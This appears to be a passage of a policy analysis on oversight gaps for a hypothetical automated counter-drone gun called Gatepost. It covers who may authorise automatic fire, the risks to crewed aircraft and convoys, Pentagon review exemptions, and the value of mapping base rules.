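The limits on assigning a weapon are vague because both weapons can harm bystanders. Bullets that miss come down somewhere, and jamming can disrupt the GPS and communications of passing airliners. The cell on who may authorise fire in approval mode has a good answer, but the analyst should check which list of covered bases that answer relies on. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that in May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the military services kept conflicting lists.

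The records cell has a less obvious problem, because Section 130i generally forbids keeping intercepted drone communications for more than 180 days, with exceptions for investigations, continuing security operations and legal requirements. If someone complains in the seventh month after a shootdown, the communications needed to explain it may already have been deleted.

### Who may switch to automatic mode

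The homeland policy leaves the use of force to the commander, which is enough only if the commander has time to decide. Suppose 12 drones approach together at 30 metres a second and the radar detects them 3 kilometres away, so they will arrive in 100 seconds. Even if every shot works, an operator who takes ten seconds to approve each one can stop only ten drones, and two will get through. In automatic mode, Gatepost takes three seconds per drone and can stop all 12 in 36 seconds.

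The operator can keep approving shots while waiting for permission to switch. The latest moment at which permission can arrive is:

latest switch = (time to arrival − number of drones × automatic time per shot) ÷ (1 − automatic time per shot ÷ approval time per shot)

For 12 drones this is (100 − 36) ÷ 0.7, or about 91 seconds, so the crew could telephone the commander. For 30 drones it is about 14 seconds, so only someone in the control room could answer in time.

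Either a person or the software also has to judge whether an attack exceeds what the crew can handle. If the software judges this by counting the objects it has classified as drones, a classification error can switch the system to automatic fire without anyone's authorisation, as well as make it target the wrong object. A dozen party balloons might be enough to trigger the switch. In February 2026, US border officers near El Paso reportedly used a counter-drone laser on what they took for a cartel's drone. According to The War Zone, multiple reports said that it was a Mylar balloon.

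This gap is a silence unless the base's own procedures specify who may switch the system to automatic mode. It could lead to a gun firing by itself at harmless objects near a town, or to two drones hitting a barracks because nobody was sure they were allowed to make the switch. The installation commander should be responsible for closing the gap, because local procedures are already the commander's job. A short order would be enough. It would let the duty officer in the control room make the switch, allow the software only to recommend it, and limit automatic fire to drones that are attacking. Automatic mode would end after ten minutes unless the officer renewed it. Until the commander signs the order, technicians should keep automatic mode locked.

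### A friendly or civilian aircraft in the zone

Section 130i applies only to unmanned aircraft, so it gives Gatepost's crew no authority to fire at an air ambulance. Friendly drones are harder to protect because they can look just like hostile ones. Fortune (2026) reported that in late February 2026 the US military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* reported that the incident led to expanded airspace restrictions lasting four months.

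About two weeks earlier, the El Paso incident had led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close the airspace around the city for a planned ten days, but it reopened the airspace within hours. Michigan Public (2026) wrote that this seemed to show a lack of coordination between the FAA and the Pentagon. Nothing in these reports suggests that either laser fired by itself.

Five departments have since signed an agreement on counter-drone systems. Under it, the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The agencies did not publish the text. In the announcement, Hegseth said experience on the southern border had shown that such defences can operate "safely alongside civilian aviation", although the border agency had lost a drone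 to one.

These rules mostly concern what agencies do before a system arrives. The military must also notify the FAA when it acts against a drone in US airspace, but an operator can't learn from that notification which friendly drones are flying nearby at that moment. Directive 3000.09 requires officials to verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". However, that check is part of the senior review, from which Gatepost is exempt. Its builders still have a general duty to minimise failures, but no senior official has to confirm that they considered the air ambulance.

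The gap is therefore partly an exclusion from scope and partly a lack of instructions for the crew when an unknown aircraft appears. It belongs at the top of the list because the worst plausible result is shooting down a crewed aircraft. The counter-drone task force should be responsible for fixing it, since no base commander can make the border agency share its flight data. The task force would arrange a live feed of friendly drones' positions, and the program office would stop Gatepost from firing automatically at anything larger or faster than a small drone.

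In the meantime, the base commander could suspend automatic mode whenever a crewed aircraft comes within 5 kilometres. A helicopter flying straight over the base at 60 metres a second would be within that range for 167 seconds. Twenty such flights a day would suspend the mode for about 56 minutes, or 4% of the day. An enemy could time an attack to follow a helicopter in, so Gatepost should switch to approval mode instead of shutting down.

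Approval mode does not rule out mistakes either. In 2003, a Patriot crew fired on a British Tornado. On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es, though all six Americans aboard survived. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible, which would mean that a pilot made the error, not an automatic battery.

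### The same software on a convoy

Suppose the Army mounts Gatepost on two trucks to protect a supply convoy. The Department of Defense also exempts the defence of "platforms with onboard personnel" from senior review, so the convoy version does not need one as long as somebody supervises it. The department requires a new review when a weapon's environment "substantially" changes, but only if the weapon has been through senior review before, and Gatepost has not. The Army can therefore move an exempt weapon to a new setting more easily than one that three senior officials have reviewed.

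The October memo leaves a similar gap. It tells the services to skip a second weapons safety review when the "system, configuration and use case" are the same as before, unless an important change has made the weapon riskier. If the program office describes the use case as "protecting troops from small drones", it covers both the base and the convoy. A description such as "protecting a fixed site with surveyed arcs of fire" covers only the base, so the convoy needs its own review.

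In the United States, the convoy would also have to be a covered asset. The homeland policy allows for mobile assets, and the statute's list of missions includes the transport of high-yield explosives. The case for covering a convoy of rations is weaker. It might fall under the category for other critical property, but officials have to make those decisions "on a site by site basis", which is poorly suited to a moving convoy. Abroad, section 130i does not apply, and the crew would rely on its rules of engagement.

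Moving the gun from the base to a convoy makes it more dangerous to bystanders. At the base, surveyors can mark every direction in which the gun must not fire because of nearby houses. A convoy at 60 kilometres an hour moves a kilometre every minute, so a map of houses within 2 kilometres would be largely out of date in two or three minutes. The gun is also harder to supervise. If the operator's truck loses contact with the gun truck, nobody can stop the gun, and the exemption no longer applies.

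Congress may soon encourage such systems. A May 2026 draft section in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Army set standards for autonomous weapons that protect vehicles from drones "with minimal operator intervention". One vehicle's sensors could direct another's gun. The standards would have to cover interoperability and networking, and the Army secretary could add other requirements. The draft does not mention who may authorise automatic fire or who supervises a gun that takes its targets from another vehicle. The House kept a section with the same title in the bill's December 8 text.

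The main fault is the outdated assumption that Gatepost stays in one place, and the vague term "use case" makes it worse. The task force coordinates the safety reviews, so it should be responsible for fixing both problems. It could define a use case by the weapon, its mounting, its surroundings and its targets, and require a new review when any of these changes. The under secretary for policy could issue matching guidance under Directive 3000.09. Until testers have tried Gatepost on moving trucks, convoys should use it only in approval mode.

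### Secret orders and missing rows

Three of the eight codes could change if the analyst saw more documents. The DoD Office of Inspector General identified more than 20 Pentagon documents on domestic counter-drone operations, most of them secret. The base's own procedures may also already name the duty officer, in which case the first finding would no longer apply. Outsiders should therefore treat their findings as questions to put to the base.

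But secret orders do not always fill the gaps. The inspector general's staff read them and found that some contradict one another and do not cover certain aspects of authority and capability. Officials within a single service also disagreed about which kinds of equipment they were approved to use.

A cleared analyst can still miss behaviour that nobody listed. Suppose Gatepost jams a hostile drone, and the jamming also cuts the radio link of a friendly one nearby. The friendly drone turns for home along an unplanned route that crosses the base. Gatepost detects an unknown drone flying straight at the barracks and shoots it down. All six functions worked as designed, but no row in the table covers how they affect one another. The directive requires tests to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". That analysis is a better way to find this problem than reading policy.

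A simpler omission is that Gatepost's six functions do not include changing mode, although this is a separate decision made by a different person. The question about the switch came up only because it fitted, a little awkwardly, into the cell on who may authorise automatic fire. A seventh row for changing mode would expand the matrix from 60 cells to 70 and add questions such as who switches Gatepost back and what the log records about the change.

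### Paper answers and the cost of waiting

A base could fill its blank cells with wording that solves nothing. For example, its procedures might say that "the commander will decide based on the totality of circumstances", which names a person and repeats the official policy. With 30 drones on the way, the crew would have 14 seconds to find the commander. A reviewer who only checked that a clause existed would miss this problem, but a timed exercise would expose it.

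The October memo puts pressure on reviewers to approve requests. An official who refuses one must send written reasons to the task force. Under the corrected copy, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Neither public account of the memo mentions an equivalent label for approving a system too soon.

Hegseth is right that delay can kill. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month of an attack too big for the crew to handle, and that it would kill three people on average if Gatepost could not fire automatically. Keeping automatic mode locked would result in 0.03 expected deaths a month. If unrestricted automatic fire carries a 0.1% monthly chance of shooting down a helicopter with five people aboard, it would result in 0.005, so waiting is six times as deadly. But if the chance of a large attack is only 0.1%, waiting would result in 0.003 expected deaths a month and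 be the safer choice.

The restriction on firing near helicopters is better than both options. If it removes the risk to helicopters and the enemy does not time its attacks, it would lead to about 0.001 deaths a month at the higher attack rate and 0.0001 at the lower one. These inputs are guesses, but the comparison shows why an analyst should look for a restriction before recommending a delay. The memo allows for this, since it encourages interim and conditional approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. The base could have approval mode straight away and automatic mode once the commander signs the order.

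Mapping 60 cells at 15 minutes each takes 15 hours, which fits within the 10 days the memo gives the lawyers. Collecting the documents would probably take longer than reading them.

### Does mapping prevent failures?

The inspector general's review is the closest real example. Staff visited ten installations and activities, interviewed officials from 35 organisations, and compared the documents. They found that since 2020, a memo had required bases to buy and test counter-drone equipment before applying for permission to use it. They recommended consolidating the policies into one. The Army secretary agreed, but the recommendation was still open in January 2026. The review is good evidence that comparing documents finds real gaps, including some that the people working under those policies had not fixed.

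There is no comparable evidence that closing the gaps prevents accidents. The Fort Hancock shootdown happened less than three months after Hegseth signed the consolidated homeland policy, but one incident is little evidence of whether the policy works. Congress ordered another comparison in its defence act for fiscal 2026. According to DroneLife (2025), the task force's director had 180 days, until mid-June, to report how each military department interprets section 130i.

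The DoD Office of Inspector General's planned follow-up on whether the services had implemented the task force's policy might have been more informative. In June 2026, the office's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) changed the focus to whether the services' systems work together.

Nobody has compared bases that mapped their rules with bases that did not. The public reports that section 130i requires will eventually provide some data on improper shootdowns, but there will probably be too few to learn much from for years. Records of refused shots would be more useful. Whenever an operator in approval mode rejects a shot that Gatepost recommends, the crew could log the reason and the order it relied on. If the operator was right, the log records a mistake that automatic mode might have made, before anyone turns that mode on.
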